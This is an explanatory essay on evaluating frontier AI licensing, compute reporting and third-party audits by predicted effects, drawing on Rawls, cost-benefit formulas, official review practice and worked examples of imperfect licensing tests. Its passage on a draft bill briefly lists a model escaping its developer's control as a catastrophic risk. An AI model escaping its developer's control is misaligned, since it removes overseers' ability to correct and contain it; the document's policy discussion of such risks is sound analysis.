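# Judging AI licensing, compute reporting and audit rules by their predicted effects

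## Two questions: whether a rule is good and whether a person acted well

Governments can require companies to get permission before training or releasing an advanced AI model, to report how much computing power they use to train it, or to open their safety work to outside examiners. Economists, lawyers and officials usually compare such rules by predicting how much harm each would prevent, what it would cost, and how companies would respond. The engineers and executives who build the systems also face ethical questions, whether or not a law exists.

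Suppose an engineer is running safety tests on a new AI model that her company plans to release on Friday. She is halfway through testing whether it can help a criminal break into computer networks when her manager tells her to sign the release form anyway. No law in her country requires an outside audit, so nobody outside the company will look at the form.

Both halves of this case are plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to "provide premature sign-off" so that a release stays on schedule. As for the missing law, a California State Assembly committee analysis records that legislators cut a requirement for independent audits, due to start in 2030, from the state's frontier AI bill to address opponents' concerns.

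Whether the country should have an audit law is a separate question from whether the engineer should sign a form stating that the tests were complete. Signing would be wrong even if an audit law would cost a great deal and catch very little. And even if the law would be an excellent idea, its absence would not excuse her signature or give her an auditor's powers. The two questions also require different evidence. Judging the law requires knowing how dozens of companies would behave over several years, while judging the engineer requires knowing what the form states, what she knew on the day and what she was able to do.

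### The basic terms and the three instruments

Hodgson's *What Are Institutions?* (2006) defines institutions as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions". Audit laws and firms are both institutions in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* uses the word more narrowly, for organisations (or systems of organisations) made up of roles, each with its own tasks and rules. Both senses are useful here because an audit regime is a set of rules and also a set of people in roles (regulator, auditor, compliance officer). The engineer also has a role in the institution that employs her.

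A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws more often define the frontier by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The largest training runs probably passed that threshold in 2025, according to the estimate in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Regulators like training compute because it is easy to measure, though *Risk thresholds for frontier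 AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the promises take an if-then form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer promising to tighten security, restrict a model's use and monitor it in real time if the model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Some laws now require large developers to have a framework, but much of the content is still voluntary, and a company can rewrite it. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to the updated text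 of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The company cited collective action problems, in which each party does better by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off.

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. The developer has to apply, supply evidence, wait, and stop if the authority refuses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes requiring a license either before a company develops a model or before it deploys the model widely. The argument for requiring it before development is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies often use models internally long before the public sees them.

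Compute reporting requires a developer or a data centre to tell an authority about large training runs, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the usual requirements into four categories: notice before a frontier training run, information about physical security and cybersecurity, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and the results of safety tests. Requiring safety test results goes some way beyond compute, as real proposals typically do.

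In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's safety claims or practices against a stated standard. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish it from audits by a company's own staff and from audits by a customer checking a supplier. They note that accountants consider an auditor independent if it takes no money from the company except the audit fee, and that a stricter definition would rule out even the fee. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers let auditors examine the inside of the model, training records and governance documents, and interview staff.

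The three instruments would have different effects on the engineer's Friday. Under a release licence, the model could not ship until the authority approved it, and the half-finished tests would make the application incomplete. Under compute reporting alone, the authority would know that a large training run had taken place, and the model would ship. Under an audit law, an auditor would eventually compare her form with the test logs, either before Friday or as much as eight months later, depending on how the legislature had written the law.

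A rule's name is an unreliable guide to how it works. Guha and colleagues point out that pesticide "registration" in the United States is effectively a licence, because an agency weighs costs and benefits and then approves or refuses the product. A reporting duty expensive enough to keep most firms out would also work much like a licence. It is safer to classify a rule by what the developer must do and what happens if it does not.

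### Rawls on practices and the acts that fall under them

*Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), by the American philosopher John Rawls, is a well-known statement of the difference between judging a rule and judging a person. Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. By a practice he meant an activity defined by a system of rules that sets up offices, moves, penalties and defences, such as trials, parliaments and baseball.

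Rawls's first example is punishment. A son asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and that a court tried him and found him guilty. If the son asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father says that it protects good people from bad ones and lets people sleep at night. The judge looks back at what J did, while the legislator considers what a system of criminal law will do for society. Philosophers had long treated desert and consequences as the bases of rival theories of punishment. Rawls proposed that each gives the right kind of answer to a different question, and that people in different offices have to answer the two questions.

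Rawls then answered the philosopher E. F. Carritt, who had objected that if only consequences matter, officials might be right to hang an innocent man during a crime wave, provided everyone believed him guilty. Rawls asked who would decide this, and by what authority. He imagined an institution called "telishment", whose officials may frame an innocent person for a crime during a wave of similar crimes if they think it serves society. Once these powers are spelled out, the idea looks terrible, because nobody can check the officials, citizens cannot tell whether a convict is guilty, and everyone has reason to fear being next. Rawls added that punishment works rather like a price system, which cannot guide people's conduct if the prices are random.

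This reply applies fairly directly to AI regulation. "Somebody should have stopped that release" is a judgment about one case. It becomes an argument for a regulator only when it specifies who may stop releases, what evidence they need, and who checks them.

The second example, promising, bears more closely on the engineer. Suppose a son makes a promise to his dying father about the estate, with no one else present. Breaking it would not damage the general practice of promising, since nobody would find out. On a simple reading of utilitarianism (the view that only the total good matters), the son may therefore break it if that would be even slightly better overall. Rawls thought this misunderstood what a promise is. The point of the practice is that the person who promises gives up the right to weigh the consequences later and decide whether to keep his word, so that others can plan around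 him. He still has some excuses, such as that keeping the promise would have extremely severe results, but he cannot use the excuse that breaking it was best on the whole.

Two ideas of what a rule is underlie this distinction. On what Rawls called the summary view, rules are rules of thumb that record what has usually worked, and anyone may set one aside when the case looks unusual. On the practice view, the rules make the action possible. A batter isn't entitled to a fourth strike under the rules of baseball just because it would be best on this occasion. He may campaign to change the rules, but he would be doing so as a reformer rather than as a batter.

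An auditor's certificate fits the practice view well. It is useful to outsiders only because the auditor is not free to sign whenever signing seems best. An auditor might pass a developer with half-finished tests to keep a more careless rival from taking the market. That is not a valid reason within the practice, even if the auditor's prediction about the rival is correct.

The engineer's position is harder. In her country the only practices that apply are the company's form, perhaps its safety framework, and whatever her profession expects of her. If the form reads "all tests complete", she cannot honestly sign it. But no established practice settles whether she should also go to her manager's superiors, resign, or tell a journalist, and Rawls did not claim that one would. In his closing footnote he wrote that he thought practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life, and that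 his account suits legal and law-like arguments better than the more complex moral ones.

### What is judged, and by what standard

In his examples, Rawls judges institutions by their results and individual acts by rules. But institutions and persons can each be judged by either results or duties, and all four combinations occur in arguments about AI.

| | By results | By duties or rights |
|---|---|---|
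| **An institution** | Would an audit law prevent enough harm to justify its cost? | Does a licensing law respect developers' freedom of speech and their right to a fair procedure? |
| **A person** | Did the engineer's refusal to sign make a harmful release less likely? | Did the engineer tell the truth on the form? |

The work of constitutional lawyers belongs in the top right-hand cell. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that licensing could survive a constitutional challenge in the United States, partly because its procedures would protect developers who felt wronged by a decision. Counting the accidents that a licence prevents would not show whether that conclusion is right.

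The case in the bottom left-hand cell is less comfortable. Suppose the engineer refuses to sign, a colleague signs an hour later, and the model ships on time. She did what duty required, but judged by results she achieved nothing and may have deprived the team of its most careful member. Results also depend on luck. If she had signed and the model had proved harmless, her statement would have been just as false. A sensible results standard therefore judges people by what they could reasonably expect to follow from an act, which is fairer than judging them by what actually followed.

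Distinguishing what is being judged from the standard used to judge it prevents some bad inferences. A chief executive may support a licensing law purely to keep smaller rivals out of the market, and the law may still be a good one. An honest and hard-working regulator may run a scheme that protects nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether institutions and people should ultimately be judged by different standards, but both sides need to know whether they are discussing an institution or a person.

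Whatever the answer, judging a rule differs in practice from judging a person's action. A law's effects depend on enforcement. "Ignored laws are not rules", as Hodgson puts it, so authorities have to enforce a new law until compliance becomes customary. The effects also depend on how people react, and their reactions can work against the law's purpose. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which advisers who had to disclose their conflicts of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients felt more awkward about turning it down. The same article warns that heavy registration duties could burden the independent researchers who supply much of what governments know about AI models. Anyone judging an audit law by its results therefore has to predict how developers, auditors and rivals will behave, as well as read the text.

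A norm for a person has to work under tighter limits on knowledge and power. The engineer does not know what the unfinished tests would have shown or what a competitor plans to release next month, and she probably cannot delay the launch by herself. She has no way to apply "Release the model only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms", because she cannot do the calculation, and her manager is waiting for an answer. She can apply "Do not sign for a test that has not run, and tell someone who can stop the release" using facts she already has. Her chief executive, who set the date and can move it, knows more and can do more, so a norm for executives can require more.

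## How a rule's effects are estimated before it is adopted

Analysts usually predict a rule's effects in steps. They estimate what would happen without the rule, which developers it would cover, how many of those would obey, what they would do differently, and how much harm that would prevent. Then they subtract the costs. An error at any step carries through to the final estimate.

### From the legal text to the harm

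The baseline is what would happen without the rule. It differs from the present because companies and other governments will keep changing what they do. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a consultancy study that the UK government commissioned and published, compared two possible AI regimes with a baseline of no new British regulation. Even for that baseline, the consultants assumed that other countries would bring in AI laws, starting with the European Union's AI Act.

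The baseline for a frontier audit law has to include the tests that developers would run anyway. If a company would have checked its model for hacking ability without the law, an analyst cannot count that check as an effect of the law. But voluntary promises can weaken, as Anthropic's did in February 2026, so an analyst who assumes that today's testing will continue for ten years may underestimate the law's effect.

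The next step is to estimate the rule's coverage, and uncertainty about it can greatly change the overall estimate. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives an example from California's privacy rules. The state's economists did not know how many of 52,326 businesses would have to carry out a new kind of risk assessment. The first-year cost would be $89 million if a quarter of them did and $354 million if all of them did. A frontier rule covers few firms, and it is harder to estimate how much of the danger comes from them. A compute threshold may miss a smaller model that is good at one dangerous thing, and a national law may miss a foreign developer.

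Frontier Economics expected each business to check whether the rules applied to it and whether it already met them. A business that fell short would then decide whether to comply, leave the market or risk a penalty.

Compliance may also change very little. A developer can file every form on time and release the same model it would have released anyway. If the developer does change what it does, the change still has to make harm less likely or less severe. An extra month of testing lowers the chance of a disaster only if the tests find the dangerous ability and the company then acts on the result. A duty to be able to shut a model down quickly could limit the harm by stopping later attacks, even if it doesn't prevent the first.

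These steps multiply, so the total effect is smaller than any one of them suggests. In an invented example, the chance of some AI catastrophe is 2% a year without the rule. The developers under the rule account for 80% of that risk, and three quarters of their share lies with companies that comply. Half of those companies change their conduct enough to halve the risk they pose. Since 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.15, the rule removes only 15% of the risk and lowers the yearly chance from 2% to 1.7%.

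Rules also have costs. Companies pay staff and lawyers, the public pays for the regulator, and customers wait longer for useful products, some of which never appear. In Frontier Economics' model, bans cost the AI market far more than compliance did. The consultants assumed that a ban would remove firms with average revenues, while compliance costs would drive out the least profitable ones. Companies could also partly offset compliance costs by raising prices or cutting research, which a banned company cannot do.

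A rule's side effects may increase risk as well as cost. If a rule holds back a model that would have helped companies find their own security flaws, those flaws stay open longer. A strict rule could also shift business to less careful developers.

### The net-benefit formula and a break-even example

Economists put the pieces together in a formula like this one:

**Net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × H + B − C − D − E**

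Here p₀ is the yearly probability of the harm without the rule, p₁ is the yearly probability with it, and H is the size of the harm in dollars. B is any other benefits, such as greater public trust. C, D and E are the costs of compliance, delay and enforcement. If the rule also makes the harm smaller when it occurs, the first term becomes p₀H₀ − p₁H₁, where H₀ is the size of the harm without the rule and H₁ is the size with it.

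Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe with or without the rule. Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem by calculating how much the rule would have to lower the probability for its benefits to equal its costs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs $5 billion a year in total and is meant to prevent a $1 trillion harm. Ignoring other benefits, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by 0.5 percentage points ($5 billion divided by $1 trillion). The rule in the earlier example lowered the probability by only 0.3 points, so it would prevent $3 billion of expected harm a year, $2 billion less than it costs. Perfect compliance would raise the reduction to 0.4 points, which still isn't enough to break even.

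If the harm is ten times larger, at $10 trillion, the rule needs to lower the probability by only 0.05 percentage points to break even. The same mediocre rule would then prevent $30 billion of expected harm a year at a cost of $5 billion. People who disagree about whether to adopt it may therefore be disagreeing about how bad the worst case is.

Weak enforcement, by contrast, means a rule must be more effective to justify its cost. Suppose the authority enforces the rule against only half the developers, the rest ignore it, and the reduction in risk falls by half. If the rule still costs $5 billion, it must be able to cut the probability of harm by a full percentage point under full enforcement, or by 0.1 points for the $10 trillion harm. If the cost also halves, because companies that ignore the rule spend nothing on it, the requirement returns to its original level. Assuming that the reduction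 in risk falls only by half probably overstates the rule's benefit, since the developers most willing to ignore it may also be the most dangerous.

A break-even figure needs to be compared with the baseline risk. If the $1 trillion harm has only a 0.4% chance of happening each year without the rule, a $5 billion rule can't pay for itself even if it removes the risk completely. If the chance is 2%, the rule has to remove a quarter of the risk, which is demanding but not absurd for an audit law.

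If a rule cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1.5%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 86%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked, so analysts have to look for evidence at the earlier steps.

### Official review in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Governments routinely do much of this. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, traces the American practice to a 1993 executive order by President Clinton that requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, oversees the process, and its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews agencies' drafts. The requirement applies only to agencies, so Congress could pass an AI law without this analysis.

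In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the guidance on how to do the analysis. President Trump ordered the new version withdrawn in January 2025, and the budget office reinstated the 2003 version the next month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The difference between the two versions could matter a good deal for AI, because they discount future benefits at different rates. Discounting means counting a dollar of harm prevented in twenty years as worth less than a dollar today. The 2023 text used a standard rate of 2% a year, while the 2003 text uses 3% and 7%. Preventing a $1 trillion harm twenty years from now is worth about $673 billion today at 2%, but about $258 billion at 7%.

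The order that withdrew the 2023 text also set a ten-for-one rule, which requires an agency that wants a new regulation to identify ten old ones to remove. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, gave agencies instructions for applying it. The number of repeals doesn't depend on a regulation's benefits, so an AI rule with large benefits would need as many as a useless one. The National Law Review reported that in October 2025 the budget office also told agencies to presume that deregulatory actions are exempt from some of the consultation and analysis that other executive orders require. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that agencies are now overlooking key benefits of the regulations they are rolling back.

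Practice up to 2024 suggests that the cost-benefit requirement alone was unlikely to block a frontier AI rule. Agencies often wrote the analysis after they had decided on the rule, and many analyses were a few pages of description that gave reviewers little basis for objecting to it. Agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during OIRA's review, counting withdrawals for any reason. When a president wanted a strict rule, that usually mattered more than the estimated costs and benefits.

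Courts were a bigger obstacle, as roughly 30% of the rules challenged in court failed. But most challenges were about procedure or legal authority. When judges did look at the economics, they mainly asked whether the agency had given a reason for its choices, and an agency could explain in words why it couldn't quantify a benefit. That would help an agency trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe.

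This may not hold in the future, for two reasons. First, the Supreme Court in 2024 ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and judges may also become less willing to accept agencies' economic analysis. Second, the evidence comes mostly from an administration that favored regulation. An administration that opposes regulation can stop a rule at OIRA even if the rule's analysis is strong.

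In Europe the equivalent document is an impact assessment, which compares several ways of acting with doing nothing. The European Commission considered five possible regimes in its assessment before it proposed the AI Act. Frontier Economics noted that the assessment dealt mainly with the costs of regulation.

The consultants' own study for the British government shows how lopsided the numbers can be. They followed official guidance, drew a causal chain for each option from the regulator's funding to the effects on companies and consumers, and put figures on whatever they could. A central AI regulator would cost £38 million to set up and £50 million a year to staff, with about 500 people at roughly £100,000 each. There might be more than 100,000 companies that build AI for their own use, and they would spend over £37 million just reading the rules.

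But they concluded that nobody could yet quantify the benefit of preventing harm through the rules. They could offer only an illustration, using an estimate that put the cost of workplace discrimination in the UK at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that cost, and regulation cut the chance of a discriminatory outcome by 10%, the benefit would be about £100 million. Both percentages are hypothetical, so the result shows only the possible scale of the benefit.

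The consultants quantified only one benefit, consumer trust, and had thin evidence for it. The study drew on interviews with seven AI companies, a workshop with seven firms, and conversations with one regulator and two AI experts. It covered discrimination, manipulation and online abuse, for which at least some cost estimates exist, but did not try to value the prevention of a catastrophe. The consultants warned against concluding from the figures alone that AI regulation brings only costs.

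### The dispute over reporting hours

Cost estimates can be weak, even though costs are supposed to be the easy part of predicting a rule's effects. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report very large training runs and computing clusters every quarter. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The Bureau gave no figure per company and did not estimate the benefits.

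Rinehart calculated the figure of 333 hours per company by dividing 5,000 hours by 15 companies, though people sometimes quote it as an official estimate. If only five companies had qualified, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

Trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. They had an interest in a high figure, though that does not make them wrong. As another check, Rinehart asked three language models to play a compliance officer at a company under the rule and estimate the hours needed in the first year. ChatGPT's answer was 280, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

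Rinehart took his experiment, which also covered two Californian privacy rules, as a sign that governments systematically underestimate the burden. The evidence for this is poor in the case of the reporting rule. One model estimated fewer than 333 hours, one estimated slightly more, and only Claude's estimate was far higher. Nobody compared these estimates with the time real companies spent on a similar task. The three models disagreed by a factor of four, which gives little reason to trust any of them, and Rinehart called all such estimates "heroic".

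The Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours deserves no more confidence, because the notice does not explain where it came from. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The Bureau could have based its estimate on better evidence by asking AI companies how long they took to answer the compulsory survey it sent them in January 2024.

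Even so, the dispute probably doesn't affect whether the rule was worth having. The highest figure in Rinehart's article comes from Peko Wan, whose company helps shops accept cryptocurrency. She put the cost at up to $815,500 a year per company, or about $12 million a year for 15 companies. At that cost, reporting would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of a $1 trillion harm by about one in 80,000.

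The reporting rule might not do even that, since a report prevents nothing until someone acts on it. The estimate of hours also leaves out possible harms, such as a leak from a government database of AI companies' security measures. Still, both sides argued about the hours, which mattered least, and nobody put a number on the benefit.

### Where the predictions come from

Analysts can estimate a rule's effects using evidence from other industries, expert judgment, and early data from AI rules already in force. Each source is useful for a different step between the rule and its effects.

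Comparisons with other industries work fairly well for estimating administrative costs. To estimate how many more staff existing British regulators would need to handle AI, Frontier Economics started from the average staff of nine of them, about 500 people. It assumed that each of 61 regulators would need 1.5% more staff, or 458 people in total. The average came from real organisations, but the 1.5% was an assumption agreed with the government. Other industries also show how people respond to rules, but they are a poorer guide to the probability of an AI catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so regulators can't compare its frequency before and after a new rule, as aviation regulators can with crashes.

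Expert forecasts can cover the part of the chain that has no records. The most relevant kind is a conditional forecast, in which people give two probabilities for the same event, one if a policy passes and one if it does not. For example, they might estimate the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030 if Congress passes an audit law next year, and the chance if it does nothing. The difference between the two probabilities is not necessarily the p₀ − p₁ in the formula.

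Comparing forecasts of what happens with and without a law can badly mislead, because the forecasts can mix the law's effect with the reasons for passing it. Suppose forecasters put the risk of a cyberattack at 3% if an audit law passes and 2% if it fails. They may do so without believing that audits cause cyberattacks, because Congress is more likely to pass a strict law after a frightening incident. A world with the law is therefore also likely to be one in which AI has turned out to be more dangerous.

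A better question would hold those reasons fixed. The organisers could ask forecasters to imagine that the vote is tied and that the result depends on whether one senator's flight arrives on time. Even then, the law will either pass or fail, so nobody can directly check the difference between the two forecasts. Forecasts about earlier steps are easier to test. If the question were "How many developers will delay a release after an audit in the law's first two years?", we would know the answer soon enough to see which forecasters to trust on the next question.

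Early data is the best evidence about compliance, because it records what companies did. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, so officials can begin to see which documents developers produce and whether they change their testing. But this evidence doesn't show whether the rules make a catastrophe less likely. It also comes from the first years of a law, when public attention is high, and companies may be less careful later.

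A sensible estimate would use all three and show which numbers come from each. If the compliance rate comes from European data, the staffing figure from other regulators and the reduction in risk from the judgment of ten experts, readers can see that they should trust the risk figure least.

### Scoring a law on paper

Comparisons of national AI laws often produce scores, which are easy to mistake for predictions of the laws' effects. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about the difference. It covers seven countries and the European Union and applies 25 criteria in five categories, including safety, enforceability and users' rights. Evaluators gather each jurisdiction's official laws, strategies and guidance up to a fixed date, here August 2026, and score them from 1 to 5. A 1 means that a proper search found no provision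 on the subject, and a 5 means that the provisions are detailed and specify who must do what.

The framework does not estimate whether enforcement will succeed or what results will follow. In its example for legal force, evaluators who look only at the main AI-specific documents give the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5 each, because both are binding laws, and give Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework a 2. Singapore's companies might still follow their guidance more closely than European companies follow the Act. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that their method can underrate informal rules that strongly shape behaviour and overrate a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces.

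A law can also score high and still have poor results because the framework's overall score is an average, which by default weights the five categories equally. A law that scored 5 in four categories and 1 in the other would average 4.2. But the steps from a rule to its effects multiply, so a law that no one enforces and companies ignore has no effect, however good the rest of its text is. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend starting with the category scores for a related reason, since a strong result in one area can hide a weak one elsewhere.

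These scores are still useful evidence about particular steps. If a law names no authority to carry out inspections, an analyst should lower the estimate of compliance, but cannot tell from the score how much to lower it. Prabhakar and colleagues leave it to later studies to compare scores with enforcement actions, compliance records and incident data. Until someone does this, it will not be known how much more harm is prevented when a score rises from 3 to 4.

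### When costs are countable and catastrophes are not

Many people distrust this approach because nobody can document a catastrophe that did not happen the way a company can document its compliance costs. They argue that a cost-benefit table will therefore give more weight to the costs, which are stated in numbers, than to the benefits, which are only described in words. The British study suggests that this is a real danger.

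Break-even analysis is a partial answer because the analyst does not have to state the probability of a catastrophe. The analyst asks a narrower question instead, such as whether an audit law could plausibly remove a quarter of the risk. People who disagree about other questions can often argue usefully about this one, because they can look at what auditors would examine and what they would be likely to miss.

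But almost any rule passes the break-even test if the harm is large enough. Against a harm of $1,000 trillion, the $5 billion rule needs to lower the yearly probability by only 0.0005 percentage points, or one in 200,000. No one can tell whether a real law would lower the probability by that much or raise it by the same amount, say by delaying a model that would have helped defenders. With stakes this high, the main question is whether the rule lowers the risk at all, and the break-even figure doesn't help much with that. Passing the test also doesn't make a rule the best option, since a cheaper rule might achieve the same reduction.

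Ranges show the uncertainty in an estimate better than single numbers do. Suppose a rule would cost between $2 billion and $8 billion a year and would lower the annual chance of a $1 trillion harm by between 0.05 and 1 percentage point. The expected benefit is between $0.5 billion and $10 billion a year, so the net result could be anywhere from a $7.5 billion loss to an $8 billion gain. That range doesn't settle whether the rule is worth adopting, but officials can see that better evidence on the risk reduction would narrow it more than better evidence on costs.

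The value of such evidence can be estimated before anyone collects it. A legislature might see a 40% chance that its $5 billion rule would lower the risk by a full percentage point, for a net gain of $5 billion a year, and a 60% chance that the rule would achieve nothing and waste the $5 billion. On average the rule would lose $1 billion a year, so the legislature should reject it. But if a study could show in advance whether the rule works, the legislature could adopt it only if it does, which would be worth 40% of $5 billion, or $2 billion a year on average. A perfect study is impossible, but even a mediocre one could justify a fairly large budget.

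This argument favours adopting cheap measures that produce information, such as reporting duties at $12 million a year or pilot audits, before expensive ones that depend on that information. But information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Delay can also cost more than it saves. If the rule would have lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm by one percentage point, each year of study adds $10 billion in expected harm and saves the $5 billion the rule would have cost.

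## Licensing: permission before training or release

Licensing is the strictest of the three instruments because a company must wait for approval even if it has broken no rule. The licensing authority can therefore do harm by approving a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, gave an early and detailed account of how licensing might work. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would probably have needed the licences. They presented licensing as the most demanding way to enforce safety standards, beyond voluntary certification and fines. They thought it was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also wanted governments to invest early in safety standards,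 testing methods and expert staff.

In September 2026, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told US senators that the most advanced systems already present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, but did not ask for licensing by name.

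### From the application to the withdrawal

A licensing law first has to specify who needs a licence and for what. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides developing a frontier model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in one of them and another before letting customers use it. A legislature could instead require only the deployment licence and make it depend on how securely the company had trained the model.

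Regulators in other fields already license the earlier stages. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and people who handle the most dangerous germs and toxins must usually register with the government and accept inspections. But before training there is no model to test, so a regulator deciding whether to grant a development licence can only assess the company, for example by checking whether its security would stop a thief or whether it keeps records of its safety incidents.

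Licensing proposals differ on who bears the burden of proof. Smith would require a developer to show that its model behaves safely, so a model with inconclusive test results would stay off the market. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress puts the burden on the government instead, so the same model could be released. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

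One body can run the tests and another can decide whether to grant the license. In drug regulation, the company runs the trials and the agency reviews the results. An AI authority could likewise review developers' tests, hire outside testers, or test the models itself. Smith considers giving the decision to the Commerce Department, which has worked on AI testing and chip exports, the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and knows how to protect nuclear secrets, or a new agency. He thinks technical staff, money and, above all, speed matter whichever one the government chooses.

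An approval usually comes with conditions. The authority might require a company to add safeguards before releasing a model, watch for dangerous uses afterward, and repeat its risk assessment if someone discovers a new ability in the model. Conditions give the authority an option between refusing a doubtful model and approving it outright.

The authority can withdraw a company's licence, as financial regulators can withdraw a bank's. This is effective if the model runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may already have a copy, and withdrawing the licence only stops the company from distributing more. The authority therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence before it allows a company to publish weights.

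### Two arguments for asking first

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* for requiring approval in advance, because if an AI system more capable than people behaves badly, a response after the event may come too late. Governments, they say, have tended to adapt to new dangers after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and Congress reformed financial regulation only after the 2008 crisis had put millions out of work. Mark and Scher would have developers make a safety case before development begins, and would require approval before training, before the release of weights and before customers get online access.

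The case for licensing depends mainly on whether governments could recover from the first serious AI disaster. If they could, fines and lawsuits might achieve much of what licensing would, without delaying every safe model. Mark and Scher also concede that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, which weakens the argument that licensing would let governments act in time.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe a different benefit of approval regulation, their term for combining required tests with the power to refuse. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would need to convince itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. The company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Drug companies make more from their newest products than from their old ones, so even a rich company depends on the next approval.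 The same is probably true of frontier developers, whose models soon face better competitors.

Carpenter and Ezell argue from economic models and the history of drug regulation that companies would fix problems in their models before applying for a licence. For AI, this is still a prediction. If it is right, much of the benefit of licensing would come from these fixes, and a count of refusals would miss it.

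### How an imperfect test performs

Suppose developers apply to release 100 models, two of which are dangerous. The authority's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it stops 1.6 dangerous models, passes 0.4, and holds back 9.8 of the 98 safe models.

So of the 11.4 models the authority holds back, only 1.6, or 14%, are dangerous. A developer who complains that its model is safe will be right about six times out of seven, even though the test is fairly good. The licence still cuts the number of dangerous releases by 80%.

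Whether licensing is worth it depends on the cost of each kind of error. If holding back a safe model costs $300 million in lost benefits, the false refusals cost $2.94 billion in total. To break even, the licence would have to prevent an average of about $1.8 billion of harm for each dangerous model it stops, before counting the cost of the tests.

Ordinary reviews may cause more delay than false refusals. If every review takes 30 days, the 100 models wait a total of 3,000 days. If each false refusal takes another 90 days to resolve, that adds 882 days. Halving the review time would therefore save more waiting than eliminating false refusals. Developers could lose less time by preparing for launch during the review.

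Appeals would help companies that the authority wrongly refused, but they would also let some dangerous models through. If the authority gave each refused model a second test with the same error rates and allowed its release if it passed, some dangerous models that failed the first test would pass the second and be released.

| Procedure | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
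| No licence | 2 | 0 |
| One test | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| One test, with a second test on appeal | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Two tests for every model, and a refusal if either flags it | 0.08 | 18.62 |
| One better test, which wrongly flags 1% of safe models | 0.4 | 0.98 |

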